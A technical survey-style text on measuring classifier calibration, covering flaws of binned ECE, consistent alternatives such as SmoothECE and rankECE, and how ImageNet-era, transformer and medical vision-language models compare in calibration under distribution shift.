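Suppose there are only two inputs, a and b, and they are equally common. Input a always has label 0, and input b always has label 1. A model outputs the probability that the label is 1. The calibration error is the original yes-or-no version, which compares that probability with the frequency of label 1.

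One model outputs 0.5 for both inputs. Half of all inputs have label 1, so the model is perfectly calibrated and its true calibration error is 0. Another model outputs 0.49 for a and 0.51 for b. When it outputs 0.49 the label is never 1, and when it outputs 0.51 the label is always 1, so its true calibration error is

$$0.5 \times |0 - 0.49| + 0.5 \times |1 - 0.51| = 0.49.$$

Yet the second model is better, because a threshold of 0.5 now classifies every input correctly and the Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.2401. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, point out that the shift can be arbitrarily small. Outputs of 0.499999 and 0.500001 have an error of 0.499999, so the true calibration error is discontinuous. Rounding those outputs to three decimals would return the error to zero.

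Binned ECE gives either answer, depending on the bins. With 15 equal-width bins, the eighth runs from 0.467 to 0.533 and holds both 0.49 and 0.51. Their mean is 0.5 and half the labels are 1:

$$\text{ECE}_{15} = 1 \times |0.5 - 0.5| = 0.$$

With 10 bins there is an edge at 0.5. The output 0.49 falls between 0.4 and 0.5 and the output 0.51 between 0.5 and 0.6, so nothing cancels:

$$\text{ECE}_{10} = 0.5 \times |0 - 0.49| + 0.5 \times |1 - 0.51| = 0.49.$$

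Every even number of bins gives an error of 0.49, because it puts an edge at 0.5, between the two outputs. Odd numbers up to 49 give 0, because the middle bin holds both outputs. From 51 onwards the middle bin is too narrow to hold both, so odd numbers also give 0.49. More test data would not remove these differences, since the figures contain no sampling noise. Top-label ECE does not depend on the bins here, but it still jumps. Both inputs have a confidence of 0.51 and a correct prediction, so the error is 0.49 with any bins.

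The second model's true calibration error of 0.49 reflects information that users could exploit. Suppose a user can choose between a certain payoff of 0.52 and a bet that pays 1 if the label is 1 and nothing otherwise. A user who takes either model's probabilities at face value always refuses the bet. A user who knew that the second model's 0.51 means certainty would bet only on b and earn 0.76 on average, which is 0.24 more. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, show that when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the most a user can lose by trusting the probabilities is at least the square of the true calibration error and at most twice the error. The first model causes no such loss because its output contains no information to exploit. A high true calibration error can therefore mean that users are missing an opportunity, even though the tiny change in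 predictions did them no harm.

### Distance to the nearest calibrated predictor

Błasiok, Gopalan, Hu and Nakkiran propose asking instead how far the predictions would have to move for the model to become perfectly calibrated. If $f(x)$ is the model's output for input $x$, the distance from calibration is

$$\text{dCE}(f) = \min_{g \text{ calibrated}} \mathbb{E}\,|f(x) - g(x)|.$$

Every calibrated predictor sorts the inputs into groups and outputs each group's frequency of label 1. With two inputs, there are only two such predictors. One puts a and b together and outputs 0.5 for both, and the other separates them and outputs 0 and 1. The model with outputs 0.49 and 0.51 is 0.01 from the first and 0.49 from the second, so its distance from the nearest calibrated predictor is 0.01. A small change in the outputs can change this distance by at most the same amount.

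The distance is hard to compute because the number of ways to group the inputs grows very quickly with the number of inputs. It also depends on the inputs themselves, while ordinary calibration metrics use only predictions and outcomes. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a probability of 0.4 and another 100 a probability of 0.6, and half of each group is ill. In one hospital, the records contain no clue to the illness, so every patient has an even chance of being ill. The only calibrated predictor gives everyone 0.5, and the model's distance is 0.1. In another hospital, the records determine who is ill. A calibrated predictor can then swap the predictions of 10 ill patients in the first group with those of 10 healthy patients in the second, which leaves 40 ill patients among the 100 at 0.4 and 60 among the 100 at 0.6. This changes 20 of the 200 predictions by 0.2, so the distance is at most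 0.02.

Both hospitals have the same predictions and outcomes, so any metric based only on these has the same value for both, even though their distances differ. Błasiok and colleagues prove that such a metric can determine the distance only to within a quadratic relation, so it may not distinguish a distance on the order of 0.1 from one on the order of 0.01. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) cites a further limit for the version of the distance that considers only corrections to the model's outputs, as post-hoc calibration does. For this version, the number of examples needed to distinguish a distance of order $\epsilon$ from one of order $\epsilon^2$ grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs.

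Metrics with this kind of relation are called consistent calibration measures. For anyone already using binned ECE, the easiest one to adopt adds the width of the widest bin to the ECE. The sum is never below the distance from calibration. With 15 bins, the two-input model scores 0 + 0.067, which is above 0.01. Adding 0.067 to every method's score doesn't change their ranking, but it does show how little a low ECE guarantees. The full version, interval calibration error, uses the bins that minimise the sum. Here, a bin just wide enough for both outputs gives about 0.02.

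Another consistent measure, smooth calibration error, multiplies each residual (the outcome minus the prediction) by a weight $w$ that depends on the prediction, and looks for the weights between −1 and 1 that make the average largest. For the two-input model that average is

$$0.5 \times w(0.49) \times (-0.49) + 0.5 \times w(0.51) \times 0.49 = 0.245\,\big[w(0.51) - w(0.49)\big].$$

If the weights can be anything, the best choice is −1 and 1, which gives the true calibration error, 0.49. With smooth calibration error, the weights can't change faster than the predictions, so the two weights can differ by at most 0.02 and the result drops to 0.0049. Finding the best weights on real data requires solving a linear program with about as many variables as there are test examples.

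### SmoothECE step by step

Neither of these measures comes with a reliability diagram, which may be one reason why researchers kept using binned ECE. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, designed a consistent measure that does. SmoothECE replaces bins with a kernel, a bell-shaped curve that spreads each prediction over nearby values:

1. Compute the residual of every example. In the two-input case it is −0.49 for a and +0.49 for b.
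2. Spread each residual along the line from 0 to 1 with a bell curve of width $\sigma$, centred on the prediction. Any part of the curve that would run past 0 or 1 folds back inside.
3. At every point $t$ on the line, average the spread residuals over all $n$ examples. Where the curves of neighbouring predictions overlap, residuals of opposite sign cancel.
4. Take the absolute value at each point and add up the results along the line.

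$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \left|\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n K_\sigma(t, f_i)\,(y_i - f_i)\right| dt$$

Here $K_\sigma$ is the folded bell curve, $f_i$ is the prediction and $y_i$ is the outcome. Folding keeps the curve from losing weight near 0 and 1, which matters for image networks because they make many of their predictions with confidence close to 1.

The error depends on the width $\sigma$. For the two-input model it is 0.33 at $\sigma = 0.01$, 0.078 at 0.05 and 0.039 at 0.1, since wider curves overlap more. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that, in general, the error never rises as the width grows, so they can choose the $\sigma$ at which the error equals $\sigma$. A binary search finds this width by trying a value, then a larger one if the error exceeds it and a smaller one otherwise. For the two-input model the search ends at 0.062, which is both the width and the SmoothECE.

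The rule balances the risk that a very narrow kernel brings back the jump against the risk that a very wide one lets errors cancel between predictions that are far apart. For any width, randomly adjusting the model's predictions can make it perfectly calibrated, with an average change of at most $\text{smECE}_\sigma + \sigma$. At the chosen width this limit is twice the SmoothECE, so a low score guarantees that the model is near a calibrated one. $\text{smECE}_\sigma$ is also at most $1 + 1/\sigma$ times the distance from calibration, so a model very near perfect calibration cannot have a high score.

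The next table follows the two-input model as its outputs move apart.

| Outputs for a and b | Brier score | True calibration error | ECE, 10 bins | ECE, 15 bins | Distance from calibration | SmoothECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.499, 0.501 | 0.249 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| 0.49, 0.51 | 0.240 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.062 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.160 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.174 |
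| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.100 |

SmoothECE rises gradually from zero where the true calibration error jumps. The last two rows show a weakness of the distance from calibration, which is 0.1 for both models. One model's outputs, 0.4 and 0.6, are that close to calibration only because they are near the uninformative 0.5, while the other's, 0.1 and 0.9, are close to the truth. The Brier score, which doesn't require estimating calibration error, clearly separates the two models.

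Kernel smoothing is an old way to draw reliability diagrams from limited data. Błasiok and Nakkiran make it part of the definition of calibration error, because the true error without smoothing can jump after a tiny change in predictions, even if unlimited data gave the exact accuracy at every confidence.

An automatic rule for the width removes one decision, but not all papers and software follow it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, draws its smoothed diagrams with the width fixed at 0.05. According to the documentation of the Torch Uncertainty software library, its *SmoothCalibrationError* offers the automatic search but by default applies the bell curve to log-odds, which makes the curve narrower near a confidence of 1. Błasiok and Nakkiran's own package works with the probabilities directly. Two papers could therefore report different SmoothECE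 values for the same predictions. The width matters a lot for kernel estimates of calibration error in general. Zhou, Popordanoska and Blaschko (2026) report in *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration* that the usual methods of picking it, such as maximum likelihood, often give a poor width for this purpose.

*Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning* (2024) cut its test data to 5,000 points to draw a SmoothECE diagram, because the full set needed too much memory. It also found histogram binning and isotonic regression hard to compare on that diagram, which does not show how well the predictions separate right answers from wrong ones.

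### Does the jump matter for trained image models?

Chidambaram and colleagues (2024), in *How Flawed Is ECE?*, tested whether any of this affects published results. They defined logit-smoothed ECE (LS-ECE), which adds random noise $\xi$ to the model's logit $z$ and then takes the true calibration error of the noisy prediction:

$$\text{LS-ECE} = \mathbb{E}\,\Big|\,P\big(Y = 1 \mid \sigma(z + \xi)\big) - \sigma(z + \xi)\Big|$$

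In this formula, $\sigma$ turns a logit into a probability. The noise blurs the boundary between neighbouring predictions, so the measure is continuous and fairly easy to estimate. In the two-input example, 0.49 and 0.51 correspond to logits of −0.04 and 0.04. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.1, the two inputs often receive the same noisy prediction, and the error falls from 0.49 to about 0.13.

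LS-ECE again requires choosing a width, here that of the noise. The noise also miscalibrates the model slightly. The perfectly calibrated model that always outputs 0.5 has an LS-ECE of about 0.02 at the same noise level and about 0.10 if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. SmoothECE avoids this problem by computing the residuals before smoothing them, so a perfectly calibrated model scores zero at any width.

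Binned ECE closely tracked LS-ECE on pretrained image classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Blurring the logits did not change the error much, although it should have if these models behaved like the two-input example. Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that the theoretical defects of ECE may be avoidable in practice, though they describe their experiments as initial.

This is good evidence that the discontinuity has not distorted the ECE of ordinary image networks by much. Their confidences spread over a range of values, and accuracy tends to change gradually along that range, so mixing neighbouring predictions makes little difference. It is weaker support for rankings of post-hoc methods, which often differ by a few tenths of a percentage point, because two measures can track each other closely across models and still disagree on differences that small. The agreement also does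 not rule out the biases from binning and sampling.

A real model would resemble the two-input example if many of its predictions were almost equal and the small differences between them still separated right answers from wrong ones. Language models that state their confidence in round numbers come close to meeting the first condition. Suppose a system averages several stated confidences, and half its answers end up with a confidence of 0.895 and an accuracy of 85%, while the other half have a confidence of 0.905 and an accuracy of 95%. With fifteen equal-width bins, all the answers fall in the bin from 0.867 to 0.933, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so ECE is 0. With ten bins, an edge at 0.9 separates the two groups, and ECE is 0.045.

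Recalibration can create the same situation. Histogram binning erases the order of the predictions within each bin, and a programmer might restore it by adding a millionth of the original confidence to each output. No user would notice the change, but the true calibration error would again include all the variation in accuracy within each bin. Anyone using such outputs should compute ECE with several sets of bins, including some with shifted edges, or use a continuous measure.

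### Why no estimator is always accurate

No estimator of the true calibration error, jumps included, can be accurate for every model, because a network's predictions are nearly all different and each comes with a single outcome. Suppose the predictions are packed closely around 0.5. If every outcome is a fair coin toss, the model is almost perfectly calibrated. But if each exact prediction always has the same outcome, and whether that outcome is 0 or 1 varies without any pattern from one prediction to the next, the squared gap between prediction and frequency is about 0.25 everywhere.

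As long as no prediction repeats, samples from the two worlds look the same. An estimator must give the same answer on average in both, so in at least one of them it is wrong by 0.125 or more. Chatterjee and Barber state the general result in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, adapting a theorem from a 2024 work on prediction with guarantees. If a model's outputs cover any short interval around a value $c$, then for every estimator $\hat{E}_n$ based on $n$ examples,

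$$\sup_P \left|\,\mathbb{E}[\hat{E}_n] - \text{squared calibration error}\,\right| \ge \frac{c(1-c)}{2},$$

where the supremum runs over all possible distributions of inputs and outcomes. The right-hand side doesn't contain $n$, so a larger test set cannot remove the worst case. Repeated predictions would help, but Gopalan and Hu note that the number of examples needed can grow with the square root of the number of possible inputs. Guarantees therefore need an assumption, usually that accuracy doesn't fluctuate wildly as confidence changes.

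### rankECE

Chatterjee and Barber's own proposal, rankECE, keeps that assumption mild and needs no bins or kernel width. If two examples had exactly the same prediction, the product of their residuals would on average equal the squared gap at that prediction, because their chance deviations are independent and cancel. Exact matches are rare, so rankECE uses neighbours. It sorts the $n$ examples by prediction, multiplies each residual by the next one, adds the products and divides by $n$:

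$$\widehat{\text{rankECE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\big(y_{(i)} - f_{(i)}\big)\big(y_{(i+1)} - f_{(i+1)}\big)$$

The average of this estimate over many samples is never above the squared calibration error, and is below it by at most $(V + 1)/n$. Here $n$ is the number of examples and $V$ is the total up-and-down movement of the gap as the prediction goes from 0 to 1. If $V$ is 2 and there are 1,000 examples, the average is at most 0.003 too low.

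RankECE's advantage over bins is greatest when the gap changes sign often. Chatterjee and Barber analyse a model whose gap alternates between +0.2 and −0.2, so the squared error is 0.04. With 100 full cycles, ten bins can detect at most 0.004 of this error even with unlimited data, while rankECE on 10,000 examples averages between 0.032 and 0.04. Ordinary classifiers are unlikely to show this pattern.

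A more realistic test used four pretrained sentiment models on Amazon reviews, with samples of 100 to 10,000 drawn from a pool of 50,000. Chatterjee and Barber found that rankECE was closer to the reference value than binned estimates for all four models. Ten bins worked well for only two of the models, and using one bin for every 20 examples gave values that stayed too high. Results on Yelp reviews were similar. The comparison is limited because the binned estimates were not corrected for noise and the reference was itself a binned estimate, though a corrected one from the full pool.

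RankECE is noisy because it uses only neighbouring predictions. For a calibrated model with 10,000 predictions near 0.8, its standard deviation is about 0.0016. The model would fail a test for perfect calibration at the 5% level only if rankECE exceeded 0.0026, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 5 percentage points. By a rough calculation, the debiased estimator with 15 equal-mass bins has a standard deviation of about 0.00009 on the same data. Bins are therefore better when accuracy changes gradually with confidence, while rankECE is better, despite its noise, when accuracy may change abruptly. The rankECE test is also fast. It took about 0.025 milliseconds on 500 examples, compared with 60 milliseconds for one established kernel test.

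rankECE also doesn't remove the discontinuity, because it aims at the true calibration error. In a large sample from the two-input model, sorting puts all the 0.49s before all the 0.51s. Nearly every product is $0.49^2 = 0.24$, however close the two outputs are. The basic formula assumes that no two predictions are equal, so repeated values like these require an extended version.

None of these measures extends easily to many classes. SmoothECE and rankECE need one probability per example, so they can measure top-label calibration or one class at a time. Full calibration involves whole probability vectors, which have no natural order for rankECE to sort by and, when there are many classes, few close neighbours for SmoothECE to smooth over. Gopalan and Hu list four desirable properties of a calibration measure: it should be useful for decisions, efficient to estimate, stable under small changes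 and applicable to many classes. By their account, true calibration error has only the first property, smooth calibration error has the first three, and no known measure has all four.

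## Image model families from ResNets to vision transformers

Most of the networks compared so far are convolutional designs from 2017 or earlier, and Guo and colleagues found that the larger ones tended to be more accurate but worse calibrated. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested whether this still held for newer image models, using 180 models from 16 families on ImageNet and 78 altered or newly collected versions of it.

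### 180 models on ImageNet and its shifted versions

The main comparison in "Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" covers seven model families. AlexNet, from 2012, is the oldest. BiT models are ResNets pretrained on large labelled datasets, SimCLR models are ResNets pretrained without labels, and ResNeXt-WSL models learned from social media images and their hashtags. CLIP learned from pairs of images and texts, and classifies an image by comparing it with the class names. Vision transformers (ViT) cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. MLP-Mixer, like ViT, works without convolutions, and it uses only fully connected layers.

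Among the shifted datasets, ImageNet-V2 holds new photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, to ImageNet images at five levels of severity. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions, and ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them.

Minderer and colleagues used 10,000 of ImageNet's validation images to fit temperatures and the other 40,000 to compute ECE, with 100 equal-mass bins. Before any correction, the MLP-Mixer, ViT and BiT models were more accurate and better calibrated than AlexNet and the ImageNet networks of 2017, so high accuracy doesn't have to come with poor calibration.

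"Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" compared the models before and after temperature scaling, which fits a single number to correct a model's average confidence. Average confidence depends on choices such as how long the model trained, so an unscaled comparison can rank models by this easily corrected difference and hide differences that are harder to correct. Before scaling, the MLP-Mixer, ViT and BiT models overlapped on a plot of ECE against classification error. After scaling, the families separated, and the ViT models were better calibrated than the BiT models at any given accuracy.

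### Model size and pretraining

Within most families, larger models still had a slightly higher ECE on ordinary ImageNet images. One ViT had a classification error of 19.4% and an ECE of 0.010, while a larger one had an error of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017. ResNeXt-WSL was the exception, since its larger models had both lower error and lower ECE.

Under distribution shift, the effect of model size reversed in most families. As image corruption became more severe, ECE rose more slowly for larger models, and at high severity they were better calibrated than smaller ones. The reversal was clearest after temperature scaling.

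More pretraining data raised accuracy but had no consistent effect on calibration. For BiT-R50x1, the smallest BiT model, ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185 with 1.3 million pretraining images, 0.0182 with 12.8 million and 0.0185 with 300 million. For the larger BiT-R101x3, ECE was 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236 at the same three dataset sizes.

The nearly constant values for BiT-R50x1 are weaker evidence than they look, because small changes in the true calibration error would barely affect them. With 100 bins, each bin holds only 400 images, so a perfectly calibrated model with 80% accuracy could have an expected ECE of up to 0.016 from chance alone.

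Differences in accuracy usually matter more to users than these differences in ECE. Minderer and colleagues considered a system that can refuse to answer when its confidence is low, with a fixed penalty for each refusal. BiT-R152x4 had a classification error 0.08 lower than BiT-R50x1 and an ECE 0.009 higher. The more accurate model had a lower total penalty unless the system refused more than about 70% of cases.

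### Why the bias of ECE depends on accuracy

Chance inflates ECE more for some models than for others. Let $A$ be 1 when a prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let $C$ be its confidence. In a bin of $n_i$ predictions, chance raises the average squared gap by

$$\frac{1}{n_i}\big(\text{Var}[A] + \text{Var}[C] - 2\,\text{Cov}[A, C]\big).$$

If every prediction in the bin has the same confidence, this term is $p(1-p)/n_i$, where $p$ is the accuracy. It is largest at an accuracy of 50% and shrinks towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%. More accurate models also tend to have a higher covariance between confidence and correctness, which reduces the bias further.

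This can reverse a comparison. Suppose a small model is right on 75% of 40,000 images and its confidence is off by 0.010 in every bin. A large model is right on 85%, and its confidence is off by 0.013. The formula for folding gives these expected values:

| Model | True calibration error | Expected ECE, 15 bins | Expected ECE, 100 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 75% accuracy | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.019 |
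| Large, 85% accuracy | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.018 |

With 15 bins, the small model correctly appears better calibrated, but with 100 bins the large one wrongly does. Minderer and colleagues found such a reversal among BiT models. After temperature scaling, ECE was almost linearly related to classification error, but the number of bins determined whether the line sloped up or down.

The bias makes larger models look better because they are more accurate, so it cannot explain their higher ECE on ordinary images. It is a greater problem on the smaller shifted datasets. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 images, or 100 per bin, so a perfectly calibrated model with 70% accuracy could have an expected ECE of up to 0.037.

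Minderer and colleagues looked at ECE and accuracy together. They called a model Pareto-optimal if no other model was both more accurate and better calibrated. Changing the number or type of bins, or the norm, altered some models' ranks but rarely changed which models were Pareto-optimal.

Minderer and colleagues also computed the Brier score and log loss. Because both scores largely follow accuracy, they fitted a straight line predicting each score from classification error and compared how far each model lay from the line. The relations between families were largely the same as with ECE, and the largest MLP-Mixer and ViT models remained Pareto-optimal in most cases.

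### Is the architecture responsible?

Neither size nor pretraining explained the differences between families, so Minderer and colleagues suggested that architecture was a major cause, possibly because some families lack convolutions. But researchers also trained the families differently, and results from a newer convolutional family soon weakened the argument.

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, added ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows many training and design choices from transformers. The table gives some of their results, without temperature scaling.

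| Model | Type | Accuracy on ImageNet | ECE, ImageNet | ECE, ImageNet-R | ECE, ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 | Convolutional | 74.0% | 0.035 | 0.155 | 0.429 |
| BiT-R152x4 | Convolutional | 78.2% | 0.094 | 0.153 | 0.299 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 85.5% | 0.029 | 0.026 | 0.083 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 78.0% | **0.014** | 0.052 | 0.229 |
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 84.4% | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.120 |
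| Swin-B | Transformer | 84.7% | 0.084 | 0.022 | 0.088 |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 85.8% | 0.055 | **0.021** | **0.062** |

Neither convolutional networks nor transformers are consistently better calibrated. ConvNeXt-B has a lower ECE than both Swin models on ImageNet, and a lower ECE than both ViT models on the two shifted datasets. The effect of model size also depends on the family. On ImageNet, the larger BiT model has a much higher ECE than the smaller one, while the larger Swin model has a lower ECE than the smaller one.

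Image preprocessing can also affect both accuracy and calibration. BiT-R50x1 has an accuracy of 74.0% and an ECE of 0.035 in the table, but it reached 80.1% and 0.016 with different preprocessing.

### Underconfidence in ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT

In the table, Swin-B has a lower ECE on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet, although ImageNet-R is much harder. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found the same pattern in other models and traced it to underconfidence. They compared three older models (ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and a Swin transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt-B and the transformers BEiT and EVA, which were trained partly to fill in hidden parts of images). They used 15 equal-mass bins and checked the main pattern with 25 and 50.

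All three newer models were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while ViT had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. Among these six models, higher accuracy went with worse calibration, as in 2017, but the accurate models were now underconfident rather than overconfident.

Temperature scaling removed most of the difference. It cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and ViT's to 0.021, which reversed their order. This kind of problem led Minderer and colleagues to compare models after scaling.

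Six models are too few to establish a trend between generations. Pinto and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.029 for a ConvNeXt-B, less than a third of the later figure. Yet both groups took their models from the same software library, and the models' accuracies differ by less than one percentage point. Different trained weights or preprocessing might explain the gap, but in either case, knowing a model's architecture isn't enough to predict its ECE.

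On the shifted images of ImageNet-V2, the newer models' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older models' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051. On ImageNet-C, whose images are also shifted, the newer models' average ECE fell as the corruption became more severe, although their accuracy fell too.

### How a harder test can lower ECE

ECE can fall even when a model adjusts its confidence far too little on unfamiliar images, so a falling ECE doesn't necessarily mean that the model recognises them and adjusts properly. Suppose a two-class model gives every prediction on a dataset the same confidence, so that ECE is the gap between confidence and accuracy. Temperature scaling on familiar images, with a temperature of 0.63, raises the model's confidence on them from 0.80 to 0.90.

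| Images | Accuracy | Raw confidence | Raw ECE | Confidence after scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Moderate shift | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Severe shift | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.12 |

Under moderate shift, accuracy drops by 0.16 and raw confidence by only 0.08. ECE still falls from 0.10 to 0.02, because the model was underconfident on familiar images. Under severe shift it becomes overconfident and ECE rises again. Scaling corrects the model on familiar images, but it also removes the underconfidence that had happened to lower calibration error on shifted ones.

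Minderer and colleagues had already seen this in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the only underconfident family they studied. Its raw ECE fell under shift, but after temperature scaling its ECE rose under shift, as it did for every other family. It was also the only family trained with label smoothing, which lowers the training target for the correct class slightly below 1 and spreads the difference over all classes.

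The amount of label smoothing that gave EfficientNet models the lowest raw ECE depended on the severity of the distribution shift. After temperature scaling, the model trained without smoothing was the best calibrated at every severity. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) found that Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, also pushes models towards underconfidence.

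Such training methods may explain why the newer models are underconfident, but Hekler and colleagues did not test the cause. The initial underconfidence also doesn't explain all of their results. Under shift, the gap between confidence and accuracy changed less for the newer models than for the older ones, and after post-hoc calibration the newer models still had a lower ECE, even under severe shift. This suggests that their calibration degrades less on the ImageNet variants.

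Training models to make less confident predictions has a similar trade-off on other images. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied eight tasks with real shifts, such as a change of hospital scanner. Among models trained from scratch and without post-hoc calibration, combining label smoothing with a penalty on very confident predictions gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. However, better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar images.

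Recent models can also be overconfident. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on the outputs of 16 frozen image networks, including ViT, Swin and ConvNeXt models and several built for satellite images. Nearly all became overconfident when the images were degraded. At the middle level of simulated cloud, ECE exceeded 0.2 for all but one network, and the ranking of the networks by ECE was almost unrelated to their ranking on clear images (a rank correlation of 0.07).

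### Post-hoc methods on shifted images

Hekler and colleagues compared temperature scaling with three more flexible methods. Ensemble temperature scaling mixes the scaled probabilities with the original ones and with equal probabilities for all classes. A form of isotonic regression fits one increasing function to all classes together, and spline calibration fits a smooth curve. On ordinary ImageNet images, isotonic regression and splines gave a lower ECE than the two temperature methods for all six models.

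That advantage shrank as the shift grew. For ViT at the highest severity of ImageNet-C, the temperature methods were better. At the two highest severities, all four methods made EVA's calibration worse than no correction, and temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 and 0.034. They also made EVA's calibration worse on ImageNet-V2, where ConvNeXt still benefited, though ConvNeXt did not benefit on the harder ImageNet-A. As in the example above, this can happen because a correction fitted to familiar images raises an underconfident model's confidence even on images where it was already confident enough.

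Post-hoc calibration helped ResNet and ViT, which were already overconfident, more consistently on both datasets. None of the methods had much effect on the Swin transformer under shift. Results from a benchmark with mostly older models could therefore support using post-hoc calibration on shifted images, while results from one with mostly newer models could count against it.

### Biomedical images

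Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT models, all pretrained on ImageNet, on four medical datasets: breast ultrasounds, skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays. The two convolutional models, the older ResNet and the newer ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four datasets.

The ranking of post-hoc methods changed too. Temperature scaling and its ensemble version were the most reliable, while isotonic regression and splines lost the advantage they had on ImageNet. All the methods helped less on ultrasounds, retinal scans and X-rays than on skin lesions. Smaller held-out sets would favour methods with fewer parameters, although the comparison did not vary the size of those sets.

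Some of these results are based on little data. The ultrasound dataset, for example, has only 780 images. Even if all of them were used for testing, a perfectly calibrated model with 90% accuracy could have an expected ECE of up to 0.033 with 15 bins. The agreement across four datasets is therefore more convincing than the ultrasound result alone.

When Hekler and colleagues damaged the skin images, ECE rose with classification error for all four models, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. The fall in ECE seen on ImageNet did not occur, although the architectures were the same. The researchers concluded that the fall came from training, especially pretraining on large amounts of similar images, and not from the architecture itself.

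### MVC-Bench and medical vision-language models

A newer kind of medical classifier compares an image with a written description of each possible diagnosis. *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) tested the calibration of such vision-language models in more than 1,638 experiments. It included four general CLIP models and four pretrained on medical images and text: PLIP, QuiltNet, MedCLIP and BioMedCLIP. The nine datasets cover retinal photographs, tissue samples and chest X-rays.

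Most experiments left the model unchanged and trained only a short prompt on 16 examples per class. The main metric was ECE with 20 bins, reported alongside adaptive calibration error and maximum calibration error, the gap in the worst bin. The methods included temperature scaling and several changes to training, among them two forms of label smoothing.

Sharifdeen and colleagues also proposed one of the methods, multi-class margin regularization (MCM). It adds two terms to the training objective. The first widens the average gap between the correct class's logit and the logits of the other classes, and the second keeps these gaps from varying too much. The table compares MCM with prompt tuning alone in six of the twelve settings. "Familiar" means the test images come from the dataset used for tuning.

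| Model and images | Familiar, prompt tuning alone | Familiar, MCM | Shifted, prompt tuning alone | Shifted, MCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, retina | 0.044 | **0.034** | 0.337 | **0.201** |
| BioMedCLIP, retina | 0.039 | **0.028** | 0.151 | **0.129** |
| QuiltNet, retina | 0.035 | **0.024** | **0.154** | 0.237 |
| BioMedCLIP, X-ray | 0.078 | **0.057** | 0.090 | **0.080** |
| MedCLIP, X-ray | 0.240 | **0.200** | 0.290 | **0.280** |
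| PLIP, tissue | **0.070** | 0.099 | **0.186** | 0.224 |

Models with medical pretraining were usually better calibrated than the general-purpose CLIP models, but MedCLIP was very poorly calibrated on X-rays. BioMedCLIP, which was trained on a much broader collection of biomedical images and text, had about a third of MedCLIP's calibration error on familiar X-rays.

Most of the models were underconfident on familiar images, yet distribution shift usually raised their ECE. This is consistent with the ImageNet results. A model whose confidence starts only 0.04 below its accuracy soon becomes overconfident when its accuracy falls sharply, whereas ConvNeXt started with a gap more than twice as large.

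The ranking of calibration methods on familiar images did not predict their ranking on shifted images. Sharifdeen and colleagues compared the two rankings 30 times and found an average rank correlation of −0.06, with none of the correlations significantly positive. Each comparison ranked only about seven methods, so a single test could detect only a strong correlation. The average near zero is therefore better evidence than the lack of significant results.

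MCM had the lowest ECE in 10 of the 12 settings on familiar images, but in only 4 of 12 under shift. It made both tissue models worse, because they were mainly overconfident and MCM corrects underconfidence. Without MCM in the comparison, prompt tuning with no calibration method most often had the lowest ECE on familiar images.

The results for MCM need some caution because its designers also chose the datasets and the competing methods. They limited the room for tuning by fixing its two settings on validation data and keeping them the same for all models. Many of the gains are also small. For MedCLIP on retinal images, MCM lowered ECE from 0.067 to 0.049, a drop smaller than the standard deviation of 0.025 across three random seeds without MCM.

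### From one generation of models to the next

A calibration ranking of model families mainly describes the particular trained models and data tested, and earlier results would not have predicted later ones. In 2017, the most accurate networks had the highest ECE because they were overconfident. Some of the most accurate families were later among the best calibrated. In 2025, ConvNeXt had a high ECE because it was underconfident.

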